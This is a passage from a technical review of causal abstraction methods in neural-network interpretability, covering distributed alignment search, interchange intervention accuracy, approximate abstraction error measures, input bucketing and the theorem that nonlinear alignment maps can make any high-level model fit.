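where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With boundaries at 0 and 10 and $\beta = 2$, coordinate 8 takes about 72 per cent of its value from the source and the rest from the base. Training gradually shrinks $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the share is practically 100 per cent, and for testing the researchers round every share to 0 or 1.

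Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that can follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if a price lay between two bounds, and otherwise no. It was right 85 per cent of the time. They proposed four high-level models, all of which would always be right:

| What the high-level model computes on the way | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
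|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90 | about 50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86 | about 50 |
| The midpoint of the bracket, to compare the price's distance from it with half the bracket's width | 70 | about 60 |
| The bracket itself, as a single variable | 72 | about 60 |

Suppose the base input has a price of 1 dollar and a bracket from 2 to 8 dollars, and the source has a price of 5 dollars and a bracket from 3 to 7 dollars. Alpaca should answer no to the base. If we copy "above the lower bound" from the source, the price counts as inside the bracket and the answer should change to yes. If we copy the source's midpoint, which is 5 dollars, the answer should stay no, because the base price is 4 dollars away from it and half the width of the base's bracket is 3 dollars. The answer should also stay no if we copy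 the source's bracket, because 1 dollar is below its lower bound.

The two models with boundary checks clearly did better. They are compatible, because the model with both checks includes the model with one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model with both scores slightly lower because aligning two variables at once is harder. For both models, IIA was high in the middle layers just after the price, and again in later layers at the end of the prompt, as if Alpaca made the comparison early and then copied the result to where it would answer. Each variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions.

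Wu and colleagues also tested whether these alignments hold when the prompt changes. A rotation trained on the bracket from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, where its IIA was 94 per cent, had an IIA of 95 per cent on the bracket from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The score for the two checks was 83 per cent both when they put irrelevant text in front of the instructions and when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". With the changed answers, the alignment got worse in the last few layers, where Alpaca selects its output words.

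These tests matter because the IIA alone can mislead. On a copy of the network with random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The IIA of that alignment fell to 0 per cent in every robustness test. Alpaca's alignments held up, so they are decent evidence of a mechanism that works across prompts, but they don't show how Alpaca compares two prices.

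### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS as part of a longer investigation into how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" For steps of up to one full cycle, the model gets 82 per cent of such questions right for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours. Earlier research had found that language models arrange months in a circle in their activations, so Llama might answer the August question by moving six steps round the circle.

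Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, to locate the starting item, the number of steps and the answer. In the three cyclic tasks, the starting item and the number of steps both had an IIA above 95 per cent just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, the score for the starting month was about 80 points lower, and the answer had appeared. Llama evidently combines the two inputs in that feed-forward part.

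But this doesn't show how Llama combines them. Llama might go straight from August to February, or it might first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and convert 14 to February later. Both accounts have the same starting month, number of steps and answer, so DAS on months alone can't tell them apart. Feucht and colleagues did so by copying activations from the problem 6 + 8 into unrelated questions about months. If the subspace holds an ordinary sum, Llama should then answer "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention.

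Copying activations in the other direction, from month questions into addition problems, gave even stronger evidence. If Llama adds before converting to a month, activations from "six months after August" should produce 14. In over 60 per cent of such tests Llama gave the predicted sum or, oddly, the sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. Sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both correspond to March. Llama therefore adds in ordinary base 10 and converts to months afterwards. Even for month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, 63 per cent of the interventions produced the right sum. A high-level model that goes straight from inputs to answer cannot represent a correct sum followed by a wrong month.

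Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that part of layer 18. Switching them off cut Llama's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons there left it at 86 per cent. None of the 28 holds the sum, so a search for a single neuron that does would have failed. Each responds in a repeating pattern as the sum grows, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so some neurons distinguish odd from even and others track the last digit.

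The study covers one language model and only questions that count forwards. It also does not explain how Llama turns 14 into February.

### How DAS compares with other methods

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares DAS with several alternatives. The simplest copies the whole activation vector. Each of the others learns which items to copy from a fixed list of single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe activations with a few active features at a time. Only DAS uses the high-level model to learn the directions themselves.

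The table shows the IIA for three of the benchmark's variables, as an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the right option, colour questions (Gemma-2 2B) | Position of the right option, science questions (Llama-3.1 8B) | A city's continent (Gemma-2 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 74 (84) | 75 (85) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 69 (82) | 66 (71) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 72 (83) | 63 (70) |
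| Autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 47 (72) | 48 (62) |

Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that DAS did best, since it had the most supervision. Its lead over selected neurons fits the idea that variables lie along directions that combine several neurons. Sparse autoencoder features were not better units than neurons on this benchmark, though the hope that they would be was partly why sparse autoencoders were popular. No method did well on the carried digit in two-digit addition.

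Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that a team has since raised the DAS average for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 by adding nonlinear functions. They caution that the more flexible of the team's two methods may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, kept the linear subspace but dropped the executable high-level model. In their method, the user lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, and the labels come from the network's own probabilities. With the same data and training budget, the method did about as well as DAS on multiple-choice questions but worse on facts about cities.

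A strong effect can also come from the training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that copying only a direction learned by DAS often moves the output further than copying the whole source state, which includes that direction. On an older benchmark, CausalGym, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for the whole state.

The two neurons from earlier show how this can happen. Copying both raises the sum by 2, from 4 to 6. Copying only the second raises it by 4, because this leaves out the first neuron's change, which would have lowered the sum by 2. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions that overshoot. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training DAS to match the size of the network's own effect. The problem often doesn't show up in IIA, which depends only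 on which answer is most probable.

### What the user must supply

DAS automates the search for directions. The user still has to provide four things.

- **A hypothesis.** DAS needs a high-level model to produce its labels, and cannot suggest one. If every candidate scores badly, the right model may be one that nobody thought of, or the network may represent the variable nonlinearly. The method of Muratore and Mathis asks for less, but that is little help to someone who wants to extract a readable model, because the model is the part it leaves out.
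- **A site.** The user must say which layer to search and at which word or symbol of the input. Wu and colleagues tried seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a separate training run for each layer and each position in a sentence template.
- **A subspace size.** If $k$ is too small, the swap may move only part of the variable. If it is too large, other variables may come along. Feucht and colleagues tried every size up to 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition, and the largest usually scored best. Boundless DAS learns the size, but the user still picks the site.
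- **Counterfactual pairs.** These are base and source inputs, each pair with the answer that the high-level model predicts after the swap. They have to separate the variable from its rivals. Suppose the right option is second in the base and fourth in the source, and the two questions label their options with different letters. If the subspace carries the position, the network should give the base's fourth letter. If it carries the answer itself, the network should give the source's letter. With the same letters in the same order, both predictions would be "D". Careful matching seems to matter less for training. At one layer of Gemma, Muratore and Mathis scored 91.4 per cent with the benchmark's matched pairs and labels, and 90.8 when they paired a larger set of questions at random and took the labels from the network.

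## What does an imperfect score establish?

At its best layers, DAS scored between 84 and 93 per cent on the three benchmark variables above. Exact transformation allows no failures, so by that standard all three high-level models are wrong. Most useful models in science would fail it too. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of real gases, but people can still use it to predict roughly what will happen when they compress or heat one.

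An approximate abstraction holds to within a measured error. What a user can conclude from it depends heavily on how the error is measured.

### The largest error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, compare the two sides of the equation for exact transformation. If they differ, a distance $d$ between high-level states says by how much. The error is the largest distance over all allowed interventions $i$ and all inputs $u$:

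$$\max_{i,\,u}\ d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i, u)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}, u)\big)$$

The full definition also translates the inputs, using whichever translation gives the smallest error. If the error is at most $\alpha$, the high-level model is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact.

A verifier can use a bound like this. Suppose a detailed model tracks the separation between two aircraft, and a simplified model is never more than 50 feet off. To prove the aircraft stay 500 feet apart in the detailed model, it is enough to prove they stay 550 feet apart in the simplified one. An average error of 50 feet would not justify any such margin, because the error could be 1,000 feet on a rare approach.

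The bound depends on the chosen distance. If a model predicts both height and gender, a researcher who cares only about height can give gender errors zero weight, and the same model then scores much better.

Taking the largest error over all cases can also be too strict, because it includes unrealistic ones. For example, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could bring the average to 70°F, but heaters don't work that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore define a version that assigns a probability to each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. They average the error over those ways and over inputs, then take the largest average across high-level interventions. Another version bounds the probability of a serious error and ignores small ones.

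### Errors that add up

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to choosing a distance by hand because it forces people to decide how important each high-level variable is when they have only just invented it. Their paper instead uses the Jensen-Shannon distance between the probability distributions that the two models predict. This distance measures roughly how well someone who sees one outcome could tell which of the two distributions it came from, and it is zero if the distributions are the same. The error of the abstraction is the largest distance over all interventions on the high-level variables.

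Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, give a small example of this kind of error, which Rischel proposed in 2020. In their invented low-level model, 12 per cent of people get lung cancer if an intervention stops them from smoking, and 62 per cent do if it makes them smoke. A simplified model predicts 20 and 70 per cent. Both predictions are 8 points too high, but the distance is about 0.077 for the non-smokers and, by the same formula, 0.060 for the smokers. The error is the larger of the two distances, 0.077.

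Rischel and Weichwald wanted errors that behave predictably when people simplify a model in stages, and some common measures do not. They describe a room whose temperature depends on two air conditioners. One simplification ignores the second air conditioner, and a further one ignores the first as well. They measure each step by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, with both machines at their top setting. The two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but going straight from the original to the final model has an error of 1.52. The original model predicts a temperature above the minimum 39 per cent of the time, and the final one about 1 per cent. (The paper prints 0.01 per cent, but its own formulas give about 1.)

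With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, less than their sum. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the combined error never exceeds the sum. Someone could therefore reduce a network to a smaller network, reduce that to a readable causal model, and add the two errors to bound the total error. But this works only if the worst-case error of each step is known, and interpretability researchers don't usually measure it.

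### IIA is an average

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) describes a general scheme from Geiger and colleagues that covers most of these measures. To define a measure, one chooses a function that scores how similar two states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the scores into one number. For IIA, the similarity is 1 if the two models give the same output and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average.

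| Measure | What it compares | Over interventions | Over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | High-level states, by a chosen distance | Largest | Largest |
| Worst-case error with probabilities for inputs | High-level states, by a chosen distance | Largest | Average |
| Jensen-Shannon error | Probability distributions | Largest | Already in the distributions |
| IIA | Outputs, same or different | Average | Average |

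Replacing the average in IIA with the worst case would not help much. Each output either matches the high-level model's prediction or doesn't, so one failure among a million interchanges would give the worst possible score. IIA also counts all failures equally. If the high-level model predicts 14, an output of 15 counts the same as an output of 1,400. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA depends only on the high-level model's output, not on its variables, rules or graph.

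Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that an average score has a definite meaning only once the researcher has stated which inputs and interventions it averages over. For example, a test might swap each high-level variable with probability 0.1 or 0.5. The second test disturbs the network far more, so a score of 95 per cent on one is weak evidence of the score on the other.

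In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits to see how much an average can hide. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly does a task without the rest. For each circuit, they used a million pairs of inputs. They ran the circuit on one input in each pair, with the activations of everything outside it taken from the other, and measured the KL divergence between its output and the full network's.

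| Circuit | Mean divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the object? | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Which parameter comes next in a piece of documentation? | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Which year could a war that began in a given year have ended? | 2.09 | 5.31 |

In the first task, two people go somewhere, one gives an object away, and the network must name the other person. The circuit's worst failures often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. If so, the circuit would still do well on average on sentences about other objects. The circuit for the task about years did much better, and even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the network's. The researchers' test was harder than earlier tests of these circuits because it paired inputs more freely.

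Ranking explanations by average score can also select the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performs worse on new examples. Which circuit scores higher can depend on whether the test replaces the other components' activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. In one comparison using zeros, the circuits that wrongly scored higher performed about 25 points worse on average. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls for measures of worst-case faithfulness for similar reasons, especially for networks trained to misbehave in particular situations.

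### Is a model with a score of 70 per cent mostly right?

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis in which 70 per cent of interchanges succeed is mostly successful, or whether the high-level model could be completely misleading. We can't tell from the score alone, because two very different networks could both have an IIA of about 70 per cent. In one, 84 per cent of the inputs might interchange perfectly with each other while every interchange involving any other input fails. In the other, the failures might be scattered so evenly that no large group of inputs works. Only the first network has a large set of inputs on which the high-level model is right.

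The 2021 study of BERT dealt with imperfect scores by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every interchange succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid, because one failed interchange disqualifies a set. They preferred a high-level model whose description of the network can vary with the input.

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, without mistakes. They then used DAS to search every layer for each number, the sum of each pair, and the complete sum. Up to layer 4, they could find the three separate numbers with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. The change between these layers was gradual. $X + Y$ scored higher than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to $Z$ when it processes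 $Y$, but no partial sum had a perfect score at any layer. They conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs.

The high-level model that stores the complete sum, called the trivial model, scored 100 per cent at every layer. The stored variable is just the answer, so the model doesn't describe how GPT-2 computes it, and the perfect score is unimpressive.

A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different high-level model for each. For instance, a combined model of GPT-2 might use a model that adds $X + Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, one that adds $Y + Z$ first when $X$ is from 4 to 6, and the trivial model, which leaves the computation unspecified, for all other inputs. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model, so the strength in this example is 60 per cent.

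Strength and faithfulness trade off against each other. A method can reach perfect faithfulness by assigning every input to the trivial model, or maximum strength by assigning every input to one detailed model that is often wrong. Other measures of error have the same problem. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) compare a simplified model of smoking and health with a model that has a single variable with one possible value. The first has an error of 0.385 and the second has an error of zero. A search that only minimises error would pick the second, so they also measure how much information an abstraction loses.

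To build a combined model, Pîslar and colleagues first set the faithfulness they require, such as 95 per cent. They test every pair of inputs in both directions under each high-level model. For each model, they then build a group of inputs, starting with those that succeed most often and adding more as long as the IIA within the group meets the required level. They assign the largest group to its model and repeat the process with the other models and the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model. In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required faithfulness was 90 per cent or more, but not when it was 80 per cent.

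In the second task, GPT-2 had to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)", with 64 possible inputs. At perfect faithfulness, single models of layer 10 each covered at most 50 per cent of the inputs. A model that combined the value of $X$ with its value after the first operator, which either negates it or leaves it unchanged, covered 75 per cent. Another combination covered 88 per cent.

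These numbers need to be compared with the score DAS would get if its subspaces had no effect on the output. Such idle subspaces would pass every interchange for which the high-level model predicts no change. $X$ is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and the high-level model predicts that swapping the value of $X$ among those inputs changes nothing, so one idle subspace would cover 50 per cent of the inputs at perfect faithfulness. The value after the first operator is true in 16 of the other 32 inputs. A second idle subspace would cover these as well, bringing the total to 75 per cent.

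So idle subspaces would have produced the same 50 and 75 per cent. The real subspaces probably weren't idle, because all the models covered every input at a required faithfulness of 80 per cent, and an idle subspace would have an IIA of only about 75 per cent over all inputs. But the rise from 50 to 75 is weak evidence that the combined model describes GPT-2 better. The combination that covers 88 per cent is stronger evidence, since two idle subspaces could not cover more than 75 per cent there.

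The meaning of an IIA of 70 per cent depends on what a subspace that does nothing would score. In the Boolean task, such a subspace would score higher than 70 per cent. In the addition task, it would score only about 7 per cent on $X + Y$, so a score of 70 per cent would show that the tested subspace carries much of the information about the sum.

A perfect score for a combined model also covers fewer interventions than it seems to, because the search tests interchanges within each group but not between groups. If two groups of equal size together cover 75 per cent of inputs, only about 28 per cent of all input pairs have both inputs in the same group.

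### Sorting inputs into buckets

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach into a general four-step method for finding out where a high-level model works.

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed interchange reflects on the high-level model and not on the network's ability.
2. Find an alignment, for example with DAS.
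3. Draw a graph in which every input is a point. Connect two inputs if the interchange gives the predicted output in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the possible connections exist. These groups are the buckets, and the remaining inputs form a bucket of their own.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest group is computationally hard, so the search starts from the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the group densest. It can therefore miss a larger domain.

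A logic task shows what the buckets can reveal. GPT-2 saw six symbols and had to answer "true" if two particular pairs both differed, or if a third pair matched. Li and colleagues deliberately aligned the final answer with an early location, where it had an IIA of about 78 per cent. In most of the inputs in the good bucket, at least one of the first two pairs matched. For those inputs the answer depends only on the third pair. The location apparently held the result for the third pair and not the final answer, and the two happened to agree often enough to produce a respectable score. (Li and colleagues also repeat this kind of diagnosis to discover missing variables.)

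The next test used a small instruction-following model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt listed ten people, each filling a container with a liquid, as in "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked who had filled one of the containers. According to the high-level model, Gemma first finds the right sentence's position in the list, counting from 0, and then looks up the person at that position. If we copy position 2 from the source prompt into a base prompt that asks about position 9, Gemma should name the third person in the base prompt's list.

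Only 24 per cent of pairs of prompts interchanged successfully in both directions. The good bucket contained mostly questions about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, at the ends of the list, and the other bucket contained mostly questions about positions 3 to 8. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern by inspecting each position by hand. The position account therefore seems right about the ends of the list but wrong, or at least badly incomplete, about the middle.

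This domain is useful because copying between positions 0 and 9 should usually change the answer, so a location that doesn't affect the answer would not score well.

The result for factual recall looks even more striking. Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences about the language people speak in a given city. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS designed to find a subspace for the language without disturbing related facts, such as the country, continent and time zone. On new examples, the language variable had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent. But one bucket contained almost only English-speaking cities and another almost only Spanish-speaking ones, and the IIA within each was about 98 per cent.

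The 98 per cent is weak evidence that the subspace carries the language. If we swap the language of Chicago for the language of Sydney, Llama should still answer "English". A subspace that had nothing to do with language would also pass this test, as long as swapping it did no damage. To show that the subspace carries the language, we have to swap between cities with different languages, and those swaps failed. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the method kept language separate from the other facts only by destroying most of the information about language. The buckets are informative here because they expose this failure, but they do not contain a model that anyone should use.

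### Using a model that holds only for some inputs

If a good bucket passes the idle-subspace check, the user gets more than a single IIA provides. They get a stated domain in which the high-level model describes the network well, such as "questions about the first three sentences or the last one", and a classifier for deciding whether a new input belongs to that domain. The user could rely on the high-level model when the classifier accepts an input, and use some other safeguard when it doesn't.

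This is only as safe as the classifier. In the test with ten people, Li and colleagues first tried a simple rule that accepted positions 0, 1, 2 and 9. IIA was 90 per cent on the accepted inputs, and interchanges worked in both directions for 81 per cent of the pairs. A classifier that read sparse autoencoder features from inside Gemma reached 98 and 97 per cent on the same measures. For the cities, a classifier of this second kind put 90 per cent of new inputs in the right bucket.

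With the readable rule, an auditor knows in advance where the high-level model should work, but the rule includes more cases where the model fails. The internal features are more accurate, but using them means trusting another learned component. In the city task, the most important features were only loosely related to the languages, and the lists of cities in each bucket were far easier to understand.

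A classifier with 90 per cent accuracy can also be wrong about half of the inputs it accepts. Suppose a high-level model holds for 100 out of 1,000 inputs, and the classifier is right about 90 per cent of the inputs inside this domain and 90 per cent of those outside. It accepts 90 inputs from inside the domain and 90 from outside, so half of the inputs on which the user relies on the high-level model are outside its domain. For a safety claim, one would want to know the share of accepted inputs that are outside the domain, which can't be calculated from overall accuracy alone.

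Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, so we can't infer from the results what would happen with a list of 50 people or a differently worded question. Most of the high-level models they studied had a single variable, and they expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact and their errors accumulate.

The first step of the method creates a further problem for safety work. It removes every input that the network answers incorrectly, so neither the buckets nor the classifier's training examples include any of the network's mistakes. This makes sense for explaining how the network succeeds, but an auditor would also need to know whether the classifier accepts the inputs on which the network fails.

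## Can too flexible an alignment make any model fit?

Most of the scores so far come from alignment maps that only rotate the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that this freedom makes the definition nearly trivial. Under fairly mild assumptions, every high-level model that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, because some invertible map lets the model pass every interchange intervention.

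### The theorem

The proof needs five assumptions.

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some pattern of activations makes the rest of the network give that answer. The pattern need not come from a real input.
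4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable its own neuron, in an order that fits the high-level model, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the second assumption, which may look the least plausible, holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, when their weights are random. They also tested 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier research suggests that nearly all outputs are reachable in practice.

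The proof constructs an alignment map that already contains the high-level model's answers. Under hypothesis B, the network that adds three numbers computes $Y + Z$ first. The map turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, with one for $Y + Z$ and at least one left over. The inputs produce only countably many activation patterns, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The map can therefore give every pattern its own value in every coordinate, so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input.

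Suppose we now copy the coordinate for $Y + Z$ from a run on (7, 4, 5) into a run on (1, 2, 3). The copied coordinate identifies the source, so we know that $Y + Z$ is 9. The leftover coordinate still identifies the base, so we know that $X$ is 1. Together they determine hypothesis B's prediction, 10.

No ordinary input produces this combination of coordinates, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. We choose activations that make the later layers output 10. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and small changes to them leave the output the same, so there are enough to give each combination its own activations and keep the map invertible. If we do this for every combination, hypothesis B passes every test. Another map, built with 14 in place of 10, makes hypothesis A pass every test too.

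The network contributes very little here. The map is in effect a huge lookup table, and building it takes complete knowledge of both the network and the high-level model. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. Their theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### What flexible maps do in practice

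To find out what can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with a more flexible map. They replaced the rotation with a trained reversible neural network, whose input can be recovered exactly from its output.

The first experiment used a network trained on the equality task. With a rotation as the alignment, the IIA for the model that computes both relations fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally lead one to conclude that the two relations are no longer stored separately there. With the reversible network as the alignment, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where the relations are stored separately.

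They then tried a network with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the best of five runs. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

The high-level model that stores the identity of the first object was an exception. It stayed near 50 per cent even with the reversible network, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. The reversible network could fit 1,000 training pairs almost perfectly, but on the full set of 1.28 million it never got above 55 per cent, even in training. The trained network still gives different inputs different activations, but in the first layer the closest activations are about 20 times closer together among inputs that agree on both relations than among inputs that don't. This probably makes the objects' identities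 hard to extract. A bigger map might fit this model. So in practice a flexible map does not fit everything, but what it fits depends partly on how large the researcher makes it.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from earlier in training. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a Pythia model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence repeats the first name or the second. Swapping that variable's value should change who receives the mango.

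With a nonlinear map, IIA was near perfect on untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although only the two largest ever learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every step from the start. Linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

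If a model with random weights can score almost 100 per cent, a score of 100 per cent is not evidence that the trained model learned the proposed mechanism.

### Many models can fit even a tiny network

A wrong high-level model can sometimes pass even with a simple map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check possible explanations exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

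In the first of two searches, they took two high-level models of XOR, each built from simple logic gates, and tried every way of assigning the intermediate variables to groups of neurons. Both models reached an IIA of 100 per cent. They found 159 perfect assignments in total, not counting those that another assignment already covered.

In the second search, they deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR on their own. They then looked for every way to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 labelings in all, or about 536 per circuit.

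As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

Some of these explanations don't really conflict. A network might compute a value in one layer and copy it to the next, and Méloux and colleagues would count the two locations as incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four different inputs, apart from the noise they added, so few distinct tests could rule out a wrong model. But some evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to logic functions. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits that worked in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

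An explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same result for every experiment. If two extracted models give the same answer to every question a user might ask, it doesn't matter which one the user picks.

The two models of addition do not agree in this way. Suppose someone uses them as world models of a tank fed by three streams, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, which overflows if the total flow exceeds 13. In model A, the first two streams merge in a pipe before they reach the tank, and in model B, the last two do. Both models always predict the correct total from the three flows. Suppose the flows are 1, 2 and 3, and an engineer wants to install a pump that holds the flow in the shared pipe at 11. Model A predicts a total of $11 + 3 = 14$, which would make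 the tank overflow, while model B predicts $1 + 11 = 12$, which would not.

A verifier using model B would approve the pump. With unrestricted alignment maps, both models could have perfect IIA on the same network, so the engineer couldn't use the score to choose between them. The verifier could require a plan to be safe in every model that passes, but if thousands of models pass, it might approve almost nothing. Choosing the simplest model doesn't settle it either, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

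### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to go back to using rotations as alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues' proof needs a highly nonlinear map, so it does not work if only linear maps are allowed.

The best evidence for this remedy comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if the middle pair and at least one other pair match. An "overlapping" model first computes whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. A "factored" model first computes whether the middle pair matches, and whether either of the others does. They trained one network to follow the overlapping model and another to follow the factored one, using interchange intervention training, which changes a network's weights. They then tested both models on both networks. The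 table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer, in per cent.

| Network trained to follow | Model tested | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | Overlapping | 100 | near 100 |
| Overlapping | Factored | 75 | near 100 |
| Factored | Factored | 100 | near 100 |
| Factored | Overlapping | 65 | near 100 |

Linear maps identified the right model both times, while nonlinear maps did not distinguish between the two models. But the training had forced each variable into its own fixed group of neurons, so the networks stored the variables linearly by construction. The experiment therefore shows that linear maps work when storage is linear, but it can't show that ordinary training produces linear storage.

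In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give evidence for and against the assumption that networks store causal variables linearly. In its favor, later parts of a network can easily read information stored this way, and researchers have found linear variables in tasks from arithmetic to recalling facts. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But they also cite small recurrent networks that do so after learning to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector in these networks gives the symbol, and its size gives the position. A linear search could miss such a variable.

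The search results alone cannot settle the matter, since a study that allows only linear maps can only find linear variables. Sutter and colleagues say that the Pythia results make them lean towards the view that variables are stored linearly, but that they cannot justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

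Requiring a linear alignment does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues' rival models passed when aligned with groups of neurons, without even a rotation. A separate problem is that a linear intervention can succeed through a path that the network does not normally use.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without choosing a high-level model. They make altered copies of each network that should keep its algorithm, then check whether a network resembles its own copies more than it resembles the other network. On a task with six known algorithms, this separated networks that sort a list from networks that count its items. But they measure resemblance by how well a linear function turns one network's activations into the other's, so their method depends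 on linearity too. It also doesn't produce a model that a verifier could use.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless?

Linearity doesn't quite separate safe maps from unsafe ones. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a correct constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. They ask which further changes of coordinates are guaranteed to keep it constructive for any high-level model.

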